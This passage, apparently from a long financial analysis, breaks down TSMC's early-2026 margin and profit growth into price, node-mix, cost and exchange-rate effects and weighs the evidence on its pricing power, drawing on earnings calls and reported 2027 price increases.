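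The estimates are more useful for separating price from node mix, because that calculation depends mainly on how much more a wafer costs on a newer node than on an older one. Dividing a node's revenue by its estimated price per wafer gives a rough number of wafers. The next table does this for both quarters using the same prices: US$20,000 for 3-nanometre, US$16,000 for 5-nanometre (which includes 4-nanometre) and US$10,000 for 7-nanometre. The price for older nodes is the one that makes the 2026 wafer total match TSMC's actual shipments.

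| Node | Assumed price, US$ | Wafers implied, Q1 2025, thousands | Wafers implied, Q1 2026, thousands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-nanometre | 20,000 | 244 | 389 |
| 5-nanometre | 16,000 | 484 | 695 |
| 7-nanometre | 10,000 | 329 | 408 |
| All older nodes | 2,858 | 2,035 | 2,682 |
| Total implied | | 3,092 | 4,174 |
| Actual shipments | | 3,259 | 4,174 |

The calculated price for older nodes is US$2,858, close to the US$3,000 estimate for 28-nanometre, which earns more than any other older node. This suggests that the assumed prices are at least roughly right.

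At these prices, TSMC would have needed to ship 3.09 million wafers to earn its wafer revenue in early 2025. It actually shipped 5.4% more, so its prices then must have been lower than the assumed ones. If prices rose by the same percentage at every node, they rose by 5.4% over the year. The shift in node mix accounts for another 4.5%, and the two effects together make up the 10.2% increase in wafer revenue per wafer. Assuming wafer prices of US$26,000 for 3-nanometre and US$20,000 for 5-nanometre instead gives a price rise of 4.7%, so the result doesn't depend much on which estimates are right.

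The estimate depends much more on the older nodes, which make up nearly two-thirds of the wafers. If their prices and mix hadn't changed, advanced prices would have had to rise by 16% to explain the figures, more than any of the reports suggests. But the mix of older nodes probably did change, because revenue from 16- and 65-nanometre grew quickly while revenue from the oldest and presumably cheapest nodes barely grew. If that raised the average price of older wafers by 3%, the estimated price rise falls to 3.4% across all nodes, or to 10% if it applied only to advanced nodes.

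A general price increase of 3% to 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate, and it agrees fairly well with the press reports. The estimate includes any shift to more expensive versions of the same node, which TSMC doesn't report separately.

#### Did prices rise in January?

If the new prices took effect on January 1, revenue per wafer should have risen between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It rose only 1.0%, from US$8,516 to US$8,601, which at first seems to contradict the reports.

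But the mix shifted toward cheaper wafers that quarter, as 3-nanometre fell from 28% to 25% of wafer revenue and the older nodes gained share. At the prices assumed above, this shift alone would have lowered revenue per wafer by about 4%. Something else must have raised it by about 5%, and a January price rise is the obvious candidate.

The evidence is only suggestive, because TSMC rounds its fourth-quarter shares to whole percentages, and that rounding alone could put the estimate anywhere from 2% to 9%. A change in packaging revenue could also have affected the estimate. Still, the small rise in revenue per wafer is no reason to doubt that prices went up.

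### The margin in three steps

The rise in gross margin can be divided among cost per wafer, revenue per wafer in US dollars, and the exchange rate. The calculation changes one of them at a time:

1. Start with the early-2025 gross margin of 58.8% and reduce cost per wafer from NT$106,100 to NT$91,700. The margin rises to 64.4%.
2. Raise revenue per wafer by 9.8% in US dollars, but keep the old exchange rate of NT$32.88. The margin rises to 67.6%.
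3. Change the exchange rate to NT$31.59, which reduces the NT-dollar value of the same sales. The margin falls to 66.2%.

Lower cost per wafer therefore added 5.6 points, higher revenue per wafer added 3.2, and the exchange rate subtracted 1.3. These contributions depend on the order in which the changes are applied, because raising revenue per wafer by 9.8% increases the margin more when costs are 41% of revenue than after they have fallen to 36%. The table compares the calculation above with one that changes revenue per wafer first, then the exchange rate, then cost. The last column gives the range across all six orders.

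| Cause | Cost first, points | Revenue first, points | All six orders, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower cost per wafer | +5.6 | +5.3 | +5.1 to +5.8 |
| Higher US-dollar revenue per wafer | +3.2 | +3.7 | +3.2 to +3.8 |
| Exchange rate | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.7 to −1.3 |
| Total | +7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 |

Lower cost per wafer is the largest contribution in every order, at about 70% to 80% of the total. No order is more correct than the others, so each contribution is uncertain by at least the amount it varies between orders. The total is 7.5 points instead of 7.4 because it is calculated from unrounded margins.

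The 3.2 to 3.8 points for revenue per wafer are not all due to price. Newer wafers sell for more but also cost more to make, so a shift towards them raises the contribution from revenue per wafer and lowers the contribution from cost per wafer, even if the margin doesn't change. If higher prices alone had raised revenue per wafer by 5%, instead of the full 9.8%, they would have contributed 1.7 to 2.0 points. A 3% price rise would have contributed 1.0 to 1.2 points.

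The same method gives a different result for the last quarter of that year. Of the 3.9-point rise between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, lower cost per wafer accounts for about 2.9 points, the exchange rate for 0.6 and revenue per wafer for only 0.3. This split understates the effect of price, so it only partly supports TSMC's own explanation, which did not mention price. The node mix moved towards cheaper wafers, which reduced both cost and revenue per wafer. Some of the apparent cost saving came from this shift, which also hid the price rise. If prices did go up by 5% in January, they contributed about 1.7 of the 3.9 points.

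### How strongly does price affect profit?

A price change affects profit by a larger percentage than revenue because it doesn't change the cost of making the wafer. If TSMC's prices had been 1% lower in the first quarter of 2026, with the same shipments and costs, revenue would have been NT$11.3 billion lower and net income, after tax at the quarter's average rate, NT$9.4 billion lower.

That is 1.6% of the quarter's net income and 2.6% of net income in early 2025, the base for the growth rate. Profit would therefore have grown by 55.7% instead of 58.3%. Revenue growth would also have been 1.4 points lower, so the gap between profit growth and revenue growth would have narrowed by about 1.3 points. The true effect is slightly smaller because TSMC's profit-sharing bonus would also have been lower.

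TSMC shipped 28% more wafers and probably raised its prices by 3% to 5%, so volume contributed far more to the growth in profit. When a factory has spare capacity, selling 1% more wafers raises profit nearly as much as raising prices by 1%. If the extra wafers add 1% to materials, power and similar costs but nothing to depreciation or wages, they add about 2.2 points to profit growth, compared with 2.6 points for the price rise.

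The next table shows how much lower the quarter's results would have been without price rises of different sizes, assuming the same shipments and costs. It covers the reported range of rises for advanced nodes and a 5% rise on everything TSMC sells.

| Price rise to remove | Gross margin, points | Profit growth, points | Revenue growth, points | Gap, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% on advanced wafers | 0.6 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
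| 5% on advanced wafers | 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 10% on advanced wafers | 2.1 | 15.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 5% on all sales | 1.7 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

A 5% price rise on all sales would have added NT$54 billion to revenue. Without it, net income would have grown by 45.9% and revenue by 28.7%, a gap of 17.2 percentage points instead of the actual 23.2. Higher prices would then explain about a quarter of the actual gap, or about a sixth if the 5% rise applied only to advanced wafers.

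Even the 10% case leaves a gap of almost 16 points. But a 5% price increase, though small for a customer, still adds 8 to 12 points to TSMC's profit growth. If the estimate of the price increase is off by a few percentage points, the estimate of how much profit growth it caused will therefore be off by much more.

Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, a newsletter article about later price increases, estimates that an average rise of 5% on nearly US$70 billion of sales could add at least 2 points to full-year gross margin. The rise would bring in about US$3.5 billion, or 2% of the US$160 billion in revenue that the article expects for the year. Estimates of this kind can go wrong by ignoring that higher prices also raise revenue. When revenue rises by 2% and costs stay the same, a gross margin near 66% rises by only about 0.7 points.

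### Did price gains only cover inflation?

In January 2026, Simpson of Arete Research said TSMC's average wafer price had risen around 20% a year for two years, and asked whether that was the "new normal" and whether the first-quarter forecast included price increases for the newest nodes. Huang replied that past price increases had only covered inflation. He did not say what the forecast assumed about prices for the newest nodes.

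Before Huang answered, TSMC's head of investor relations, Jeff Su, pointed out that the 20% was Simpson's own estimate and combined price with node mix. TrendForce's report on the call describes a second year in which average prices "may rise" by around 20%, which sounds like a forecast, but Simpson was estimating a past increase.

TSMC's revenue per wafer rose by about 10% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and only about half of that came from higher prices. A 20% price rise would have explained much more of the growth in profit. With costs unchanged, it would have lifted the gross margin from 58.8% in early 2025 to 65.7%, which is nearly all of the year's increase.

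The figures support two of the three claims in Huang's reply well. He said the average price rises because each new node is more expensive, which fits the estimate that node mix accounts for nearly half of the increase in revenue per wafer. He also said high utilisation had done more for profitability than price. Spreading the early-2025 depreciation charge over the larger number of wafers would have added 4.2 points to gross margin, at least twice the likely effect of price. Some of those extra wafers came from higher productivity and new capacity rather than higher utilisation, but Huang named productivity as another important cause.

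His claim about inflation is harder to reconcile with the quarter's results. TSMC's costs are only about a third of its revenue, so a 1% price rise covers a cost increase of about 3%. A 5% rise on advanced wafers brought in about NT$35 billion, and inflation would have had to raise the total cost of revenue by about 10% to offset it. Depreciation on machines TSMC already owned can't rise with inflation, so costs other than depreciation would have had to rise by about 18%.

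Staff cost per wafer rose by 17%, partly because bonuses grew with profit. Other costs per wafer fell by 8.5%, or were roughly flat after adjusting for inventories. Inflation could still have been high if TSMC offset it with savings elsewhere, and we can't tell from the accounts what costs would have been without those savings. TrendForce, citing Investor.com, reported that TSMC asked suppliers in the summer of 2025 to cut their prices by an average of 10% to 20%, but not how many agreed.

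Huang's claim is more plausible in NT dollars, though he probably didn't mean it that way, because he counts the exchange rate as a separate factor. The fall in the US dollar reduced first-quarter revenue by about NT$46 billion, most of what a 5% price rise on all sales would have added. If the rise covered only advanced wafers, the weaker dollar reduced revenue by more than the higher prices added.

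His statement is easier to defend on timing. He was speaking about "the last few years", two weeks after the reported 2026 increases took effect, so first-quarter results can't disprove what he said about the earlier period. He also included the rising cost of equipment, which reaches the income statement only gradually. If TSMC raises prices now to pay for more expensive machines, the extra revenue arrives immediately, but most of the depreciation comes later. Price increases could therefore raise profit in early 2026 even if they eventually do no more than cover the cost of new equipment.

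The opposite explanation, that price increases drove the quarter's results, has even less support. The fall in cost per wafer contributed the most in every version of the breakdown. MacroMicro, an economic data provider, doesn't mention that fall and attributes the higher margins mainly to demand for high-performance computing and price rises on advanced nodes.

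## What does the quarter show about TSMC's pricing power?

Pricing power is the ability to raise prices relative to costs without losing much business. TSMC appears to have a lot of it, but its first-quarter profit growth is poor evidence of this, because profit can outgrow revenue even at a company with no control over its prices. According to its accounts, TSMC was already earning more than four times the running cost of its wafers in early 2025, and the ratio rose only moderately over the next year. The shortage of advanced chips and the lack of other suppliers suggest that TSMC could have charged considerably more than it did.

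### The Lerner index

The standard measure of pricing power is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. If a wafer sells for US$20,000 and making one more costs US$5,000, the index is 0.75. Under perfect competition, rivals undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, so the index is zero.

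For a company that sets its price to maximise profit, the index also equals 1 divided by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1%. An index of 0.75 implies an elasticity of 1.33. When customers have few alternatives, the company loses fewer sales after a price rise, so the index is higher.

The link with elasticity does not hold if a company deliberately charges less than it could, because its index is then lower than its customers' lack of alternatives would allow. The index measures the pricing power a company uses, which may be less than it has.

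Profit growth doesn't appear in either formula, because profit can grow faster than revenue even without pricing power. For example, a wind farm that has to accept the market price for its electricity has no pricing power. If its revenue is 100 in a normal month and its fixed costs are 70, its profit is 30. In a month with 25% more wind and the same price, its revenue is 125, its costs are still 70, and its profit is 55. Revenue has grown by 25% and profit by 83%.

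Much of TSMC's growth came from shipping 28% more wafers while its depreciation fell. Even without the estimated price rise, most of the gap between profit growth and revenue growth would have remained.

### The margin before depreciation

TSMC doesn't publish the marginal cost of a wafer, so the table uses cost of revenue minus depreciation as a rough substitute. Making one more wafer on an existing machine takes more materials and electricity but adds no depreciation. The table calls this measure "running costs" and takes its figures from TSMC's first-quarter accounts.

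| | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue, NT$ billion | 839.3 | 1,134.1 |
| Running costs, NT$ billion | 184.2 | 231.4 |
| Gross margin | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Gross margin before depreciation | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Revenue ÷ running costs | 4.56 | 4.90 |

TSMC's gross margin rose by about 7.5 percentage points over the year, but its margin before depreciation rose by only 1.5 points, or from 0.78 to 0.80 if treated as a Lerner index. TSMC could therefore already charge far more than its running costs before the year in which its profit grew by 58%.

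Price changes barely affect a margin this high, though. With running costs unchanged, a 5% price rise would have lifted it from 78.1% to 79.1%, a 20% rise to 81.7%, and a doubling of every price to 89.0%. The ratio in the last row is more sensitive to prices. It rose by 7.5%, which is compatible with the estimated price rise of 3% to 5% but hard to reconcile with one of 20%. The stronger NT dollar held the ratio down, but even at the early-2025 exchange rate it would have risen by no more than 12%, including the effects of node mix and cost savings.

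The substitute may overstate marginal cost because it includes some wages that TSMC would pay whether or not it made one more wafer. Leaving out all factory staff costs gives a margin of 83.8% in early 2025 and 85.9% a year later.

Depreciation on unsold wafers causes the opposite error, making the margin look too high when inventories grow. If the whole increase in inventories had been depreciation, the margin would have barely risen, from 77.4% in early 2025 to 77.5% a year later. The true figures lie between these and the ones in the table.

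More seriously, the calculation leaves out the cost of the machines, which is reasonable only while a factory has spare capacity. TSMC spent NT$351 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. Subtracting all of that, in place of depreciation, cuts the margin from 79.6% to 48.7%. This subtracts too much, because much of the spending is for future growth, but it gives a rough idea of how much of the margin over running costs TSMC needs to pay for its next factories.

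A high margin before depreciation at TSMC could reflect expensive machines, a shortage, pricing power or all three. A wind farm's margin on this measure is close to 100% because wind costs nothing, yet the farm cannot set its price. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what customers would do if TSMC charged more.

### What else could customers do?

Customers that need the most advanced chips could do very little about TSMC's prices in the short run. On TSMC's April call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said that customers were calling wafers their biggest constraint, and asked when supply would catch up. Wei gave no date and said he expected capacity to remain very tight. When Hariharan concluded that this included 2027, nobody from TSMC corrected him.

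Wei's main reason was the time it takes to add capacity. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A rival that started building in April 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Until then, only the factories that rivals already had or were building could limit what TSMC charged.

Moving a design to another foundry is also slow. A chip designer has to learn the foundry's technology, make test chips and then wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. On TSMC's July call, Wei said this takes about five years in all. In January, TSMC said customers were starting to work with it at least two to three years in advance.

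These delays make demand much less elastic over one year than over five. A customer that dislikes its 2026 price can't easily move that year's production to another foundry, but it can choose a different foundry for a chip it plans to sell in 2030.

#### Samsung and Intel

Samsung had won some business from TSMC's customers. Hariharan pointed out that Tesla, which uses TSMC, had signed deals with Samsung a few months earlier. Charles Shi of Needham noted that Samsung made Nvidia's LPU, an AI chip that came with a business Nvidia had acquired, and wondered whether this was the Samsung foundry's first real inroad into AI. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation of the chip.

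Hariharan thought customers were going elsewhere mainly because TSMC's capacity was tight. Wei responded by describing the fabs TSMC was building, without confirming or denying this. If Hariharan was right, these lost orders don't show that TSMC's prices were too high, because TSMC couldn't have filled every order anyway. They still matter in the longer run, because each AI chip Samsung makes gives it experience and makes it a more credible alternative for the next design.

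Intel is both a customer and a competitor of TSMC. Wei called it "formidable", and it has strong support from the US government. In July, analysts were particularly interested in EMIB-T, an Intel technology for joining several chips in one package, and two of them said it was gaining ground.

Wei welcomed Intel's competition in packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity was so short that it was limiting customers' growth, and a customer that can't get its chips packaged has no reason to order more wafers. Competition from Intel may therefore increase demand for TSMC's wafers, which are most of its business, though it would reduce TSMC's pricing power over packaging. Haas Liu of BofA Securities asked whether packaging might also give Intel a way into wafer manufacturing, but Wei said the two businesses were separate.

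#### Terafab

Musk announced a plan for a chip factory called Terafab shortly before the April call. Hariharan treated it as possible competition, and Wei answered with the same point about construction times, saying there were "no shortcuts".

By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. In *台积电法说会*, a Wallstreetcn account of the third-quarter call, 张 (2026) reports that Wei was open to different kinds of partnership as long as TSMC operated the plant. Wei also said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. If the talks succeed, a factory that analysts had expected to compete with TSMC would instead add to its supply, and customers would lose one of their few new alternatives.

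#### Market share

TSMC's growing share of the foundry industry is consistent with its customers having few alternatives. On TSMC's January call, Wei said that the industry had grown by 16% in 2025, less than half as fast as TSMC. He expected the industry to grow by 14% in 2026 and TSMC by close to 30%, which would raise TSMC's share from 40% to about 45%. These shares understate TSMC's position in advanced chips because the company defines the industry broadly.

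A company that gains market share while regularly raising its prices probably isn't driving many customers away. But TSMC could also have gained share simply because the advanced chips it specialises in were the fastest-growing part of the industry. Market share alone doesn't show how many of its customers would have stayed at a higher price.

Competition among chip designers doesn't help them much either, because TSMC often makes the competing chips. Wei said in July that almost all the companies designing processors for AI data centres were TSMC customers, whichever of the three main processor architectures they used. If one of them takes sales from another, TSMC may gain as much business as it loses.

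### Why doesn't TSMC charge more?

Several analysts have asked TSMC versions of this question. In April, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that other parts of the AI supply chain were earning "super normal returns", and asked whether this had changed TSMC's view of its own margins over the next two or three years. Huang replied only that TSMC planned for the long term continuously and would announce any change.

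Wei said that TSMC does not change its prices "dramatically" in response to a question from Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs, who said TSMC was so dominant that it was hard to find a company to compare it with. Wei replied that he knew TSMC's value and position, but that he first considered whether customers could succeed in their own markets. If they did, he said, TSMC would grow with them and earn enough to keep expanding.

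Huang had described TSMC's pricing policy in January as "strategic, not opportunistic". The policy is friendly to customers, but it also has a commercial reason. Customers commit to TSMC's technology years before they know what they will pay for most of their wafers. If TSMC used a shortage to raise prices sharply, customers would have good reason to take their next designs to Samsung or Intel, or to help pay for a new competitor. Charging less in 2026 than customers would have paid could therefore earn TSMC more over ten years.

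A company can easily make statements like these, and its customers can hear them, so the shortage is better evidence that TSMC has held back on price. If TSMC had raised prices until customers wanted no more wafers than it could make, it would not have needed to ration them. Yet Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of AI processor, and in April that it did not "play favorites".

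Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said in July that he and other analysts were assuming demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips to be 30% to 50% greater than TSMC's supply. Wei gave no figure, but called the gap "very big". If customers would spend the same total amount on these wafers whatever the price, TSMC could have charged 30% to 50% more and still sold all it could make.

That estimate is probably too high, because customers tend to ask for more than they will need. Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Competing companies may each be planning to win the same sales. To avoid building too much capacity, TSMC also asks the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips about their needs, and checks how their data centres are progressing.

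#### The long-term target

In January 2026, TSMC raised its long-term target for gross margin from 53% or higher to 56% or higher "through the cycle", meaning an average over good and bad years. Huang presented it as the return TSMC needed to keep investing. TSMC had spent US$167 billion on buildings and equipment in five years and US$30 billion on research, and each new node needed more expensive machines. New factories abroad and inflation were also raising its costs.

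Raising a margin target despite rising costs suggests TSMC was confident that customers would bear at least part of them. A company without pricing power would more likely have lowered its target. But Huang also expected cheaper supplies, full factories and higher output per machine to help the margin.

The new target is also far below TSMC's first-quarter margin. With that quarter's costs and shipments, TSMC could have cut all its prices by 23% and still reached 56%. The target is better read as a minimum that TSMC thinks it can defend when demand is weaker, so we can infer little from it about how much the company could charge during a boom.

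Lu said that when he asked about the old target a year earlier, Wei told him to focus on the words "and above". Lu suspected he would get the same advice about the new one.

#### The comparison with memory makers

Prices rose much further in the memory chip shortage. In July, Hariharan told TSMC that it was no longer the most profitable semiconductor manufacturer, even though it had fewer competitors than the memory makers. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin and said he would be happy with 68%, close to the 67.7% TSMC had just reported for the second quarter.

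Wei also said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four or five times over, because its customers could not survive it. The table shows how different prices would have affected the first-quarter gross margin if shipments and costs had stayed the same.

| Price level | Gross margin |
|---|---:|
| Actual prices | 66.2% |
| 10% higher | 69.3% |
| 25% higher | 73.0% |
| 2.4 times as high | 86% |
| 4 times as high | 91.6% |

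To match the memory company's 86% margin, TSMC would have needed to charge about 2.4 times as much. That is well beyond even a price rise of 30% to 50%, so the 86% margin is not a realistic estimate of what TSMC was giving up.

Memory makers' higher margin doesn't prove that they have more pricing power than TSMC. Memory chips from different companies are largely interchangeable, so their prices tend to follow the market, rising steeply in a shortage and falling steeply in a glut. A memory maker can therefore earn a very high margin because the market price is high. A foundry's product is harder to replace, and TSMC negotiates its prices with each customer. Its margin in a boom may be lower partly because it chooses to change its prices more slowly.

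The memory shortage also shows how large price rises can hurt customers. Wei said in April that higher memory prices had weakened demand for PCs and smartphones, especially in price-sensitive parts of the market. Demand for expensive smartphones was holding up better, which suited TSMC. A steep rise in wafer prices would have put more pressure on the same device makers, so by avoiding one TSMC protected some of its own future orders.

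### Can large customers push back?

A buyer that accounts for a large part of a supplier's sales can usually negotiate a better price, and TSMC's sales are concentrated enough for this to matter. Its customers are also well placed to judge its costs and its rivals' technology because they design chips.

In July, Fontanelli said that the share of TSMC's sales going to its five largest customers was becoming meaningfully larger than ever before. Wei said this did not worry him, partly because many new companies were entering the AI industry. Sales also remained concentrated in North America, where customers accounted for 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 78% in the second, according to 张.

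TSMC needs these customers to keep its factories full. If one of them moved a major product to a rival, TSMC would still have to bear the depreciation on the machines it had bought for that customer. The risk of losing a customer is much less of a threat during a shortage, because others would take the wafers. Large customers also depend on TSMC. 张 notes that Apple has no other manufacturer for its most advanced chips. Customer concentration is therefore likely to limit TSMC's prices more when the company has spare capacity than it did in early 2026.

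To reserve capacity, customers pay deposits that TSMC later refunds or deducts from their bills. The balance of these deposits fell 41%, from NT$253.5 billion at the end of March 2025 to NT$149.7 billion a year later. If TSMC had been using the shortage to impose tougher terms, one might expect the balance to have grown. This evidence is weak, because refunds of old deposits could hide new ones, but it fits the company's description of its policy better than an attempt to get as much as possible from every customer.

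### The price rises reported after April

Later price rises test whether TSMC can charge more without losing business and show whether it kept to its policy as the shortage went on.

In June, TechNews' *台積電漲價！範圍將涵蓋所有先進製程，漲價原因則是因為這個* (2026) reported that TSMC would raise prices by 5% to 10% on 7-nanometre and all newer nodes. Earlier rumours had mentioned only 3-nanometre, and industry sources cited in the article said the increases went well beyond customers' expectations.

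Reports in July suggested that the price increases would also cover older chip technologies. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) cited Taiwanese media reports that several chip design companies had received notice of higher prices on "mature" nodes, those older than 7-nanometre. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei then reported increases of up to 10% from 2027 on both advanced and mature nodes, depending on the customer and the product.

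Many later articles, including TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, repeat Nikkei's reporting, so their agreement adds little confirmation. The later articles also differ on whether TSMC had finished negotiating with customers. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, describes the talks as still under way, while TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) says that TSMC had finished them.

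#### Higher costs or a shortage?

Nikkei's explanation was that TSMC's costs had risen because materials and equipment had become more expensive and the company was building and running new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany. According to 박, TSMC was considering raising prices gradually to limit the burden on customers. The company said it based its prices on strategy and long-term value to customers, not on short-term market conditions.

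Even companies in competitive markets raise prices when everyone's costs go up, so a rise that only covers higher costs is weak evidence of pricing power. But a 10% rise on all sales would be hard to explain by costs alone, because at first-quarter margins it would cover a 30% increase in TSMC's entire cost of revenue. Depreciation on new factories could account for some of that increase, and Wei confirmed in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its machines. A 5% rise, which would cover a 15% increase in costs, is easier to explain by costs alone.

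A reported surcharge for extra capacity looks more like a response to the shortage. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, an article for Tom's Hardware, describes a basic rise of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes in 2027. Customers that want more capacity for high-performance computing chips than they originally asked for would pay the surcharge, a further 10% to 15%.

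Suppose a customer has ordered 10,000 wafers at US$20,000 each and then wants 2,000 more. If the basic price rises by 10% and the extra wafers cost 25% more than before, the customer pays US$22,000 each for the first 10,000 and US$25,000 each for the rest, so its average price rises by 12.5%. The premium lets TSMC earn more from customers with urgent needs while charging them less for the wafers they had planned to buy. It could also discourage customers from asking for wafers they may not use.

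If the report is accurate, the premium comes close to the "opportunistic" pricing that Huang ruled out in January. TSMC could reply that extra orders cost more to fill because it has to rearrange production or buy equipment at short notice. The size of the premium alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

In October, Wei spoke more openly about charging different prices. According to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026), he said TSMC's prices were flexible and varied with the technology and where the wafers were made. Higher prices for wafers from expensive foreign factories may only cover those factories' costs. Still, customers will pay the higher prices only if they value having a factory in that country or can't get enough wafers from Taiwan.

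#### How did customers and rivals respond?

The reports describe customers receiving notices and negotiating, but mention none that cancelled orders because of the new prices. North America's share of revenue rose, which also gives no sign that TSMC's largest group of customers was leaving. Neither is surprising during a shortage, because a customer that refuses to pay may lose its wafers to someone else.

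TSMC's rivals may even raise their prices too. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, reports for DIGITIMES that TSMC's planned increases had led to discussion of whether Intel and other chip companies could adjust their own prices. Customers would gain less by switching if those companies also raised prices, but if Intel doesn't, each increase at TSMC makes Intel's factories a little more attractive.

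By November, the reported figures were higher. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) says that Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of price increases for the first quarter of 2027, and that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance. The 20% refers to wafer prices in general, so TSMC's own increase may differ. If TSMC asks for more advance payments, the deposits in its accounts should start to grow again.

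So far, the price rises suggest that TSMC has substantial pricing power and uses it cautiously. An increase of 5% to 10% is small compared with a shortage that analysts put at 30% to 50% of supply. But customers' response to the 2027 prices won't be clear until those prices take effect, and the shortage makes it hard to tell whether customers are accepting them because of TSMC's particular strengths or because no one has spare wafers.

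Mature nodes should provide a clearer test of TSMC's pricing power. Wei said in July that demand for mature-node chips was not especially strong, apart from power-management chips and sensors. Other foundries, such as UMC, also make chips on older nodes. If TSMC raises its mature-node prices in 2027 and keeps its customers, a general shortage won't explain why they stayed.

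## Could margins this high last?

TSMC's gross margin stayed above the first quarter's 66.2% in the second quarter (67.7%) and the third (66.4%), and the company forecast about 66% for the fourth. New factories added costs, as TSMC had warned, but sales grew faster than it had expected. Profit also kept growing faster than revenue, though the gap, adjusted for a one-off share sale and the exchange rate, shrank each quarter.

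### Costs that had barely reached the accounts

On TSMC's April call, Huang described three pressures on the margin for the rest of 2026.

He expected 2-nanometre production to start lowering the company's gross margin in the second half, and to take 2 to 3 percentage points off the full-year margin. Based on TSMC's latest forecast, the second half should bring in about 57% of 2026 revenue. Since the loss would all fall in those six months, it would lower the second-half margin by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

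Fabs outside Taiwan, which cost more to run, would take another 2 to 3 points off the margin in their early years and 3 to 4 points later. Part of this cost was already in the accounts. The first Arizona and Kumamoto fabs had been in volume production since late 2024, and TSMC had named overseas fabs among the factors that held down its 2025 margin. Subtracting both forecast reductions from 66.2% would therefore count some of the overseas cost twice.

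The conflict in the Middle East was likely to make certain chemicals and gases more expensive, though Huang said it was too early to quantify the increase. He expected no disruption to production in the near term, because TSMC had several suppliers and a safety stock of materials such as helium and hydrogen, and Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last until at least May. Cost of revenue, excluding depreciation, amortisation and staff, came to 14% of first-quarter revenue. If all of these costs had been 10% higher, gross margin would have fallen by 1.4 points. A 10% rise in chemical and gas prices alone would have had a smaller effect, because they are only part of these costs.

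Huang said that higher output from existing machines, more sharing of capacity between nodes, and the improving margin on 3-nanometre chips would help offset these costs, but he gave no figures for any of them. The midpoint of his second-quarter forecast was a gross margin of 66.5%, which implied that these gains would be enough for the time being.

TSMC also expected to spend close to US$56 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 37% more than in 2025. That spending would affect the margin only later, through depreciation.

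### How much depreciation was on the way?

In January, TSMC forecast that depreciation would rise by a "high-teens percentage" in 2026, mainly because of 2-nanometre technology. Depreciation in 2025 was about NT$680 billion. If "high-teens" means 17% to 19%, the forecast works out to about NT$795 billion to NT$809 billion.

The first quarter's charge was NT$163.3 billion, 5.6% less than a year earlier. To meet the forecast, the charges for the other three quarters would have to total between NT$632 billion and NT$646 billion, 25% to 27% more than the NT$507 billion charged in the same quarters of 2025. Their average would be about 30% higher than the first quarter's charge.

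Depreciation was already rising in the second quarter, when it reached NT$196.2 billion, 20% more than in the first. That figure is the half-year total of NT$359.5 billion, reported in TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), minus the first quarter's depreciation. The half-year total was almost the same as a year earlier.

TSMC put about NT$1 trillion of machinery into service in the second quarter, seven times as much as in the first, while its balance of unfinished buildings and equipment fell from NT$1,742 billion to NT$1,033 billion. Spread over five years, that machinery adds about NT$50 billion to depreciation each quarter. Machinery depreciation rose by only NT$29 billion in the second quarter, partly because some older machines reached the end of their accounting life and partly, no doubt, because many of the new ones started midway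 through the quarter. The third quarter would include a full three months of depreciation on the new machines.

To match TSMC's January forecast after the slow first half, depreciation would have to reach NT$218 billion to NT$225 billion in each of the last two quarters of 2026, 36% to 40% more than in the second half of 2025. This looks achievable because so much machinery has recently entered service.

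The half-year accounts also show that depreciation rose to NT$186.0 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and then fell to about NT$161 billion in the third, a change that is not visible in the average for the two quarters. The drop therefore came one quarter before the jump in gross margin. The two may still be connected, because TSMC held about 74 days of inventory.

### The second quarter and the Vanguard shares

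In the second quarter of 2026, net income grew 77.4% and revenue 36.0%, a gap of 41.4 percentage points. The growth rates below are calculated from the accounts.

| Line | Q2 2025, NT$ billion | Q2 2026, NT$ billion | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 933.8 | 1,270.4 | 36.0% |
| Cost of revenue | 386.4 | 410.1 | 6.1% |
| Gross profit | 547.4 | 860.3 | 57.2% |
| Operating income | 463.4 | 766.6 | 65.4% |
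| Non-operating items, net | 29.6 | 95.8 | 223.6% |
| Income before tax | 493.0 | 862.4 | 74.9% |
| Net income of TSMC's own shareholders | 398.3 | 706.6 | 77.4% |

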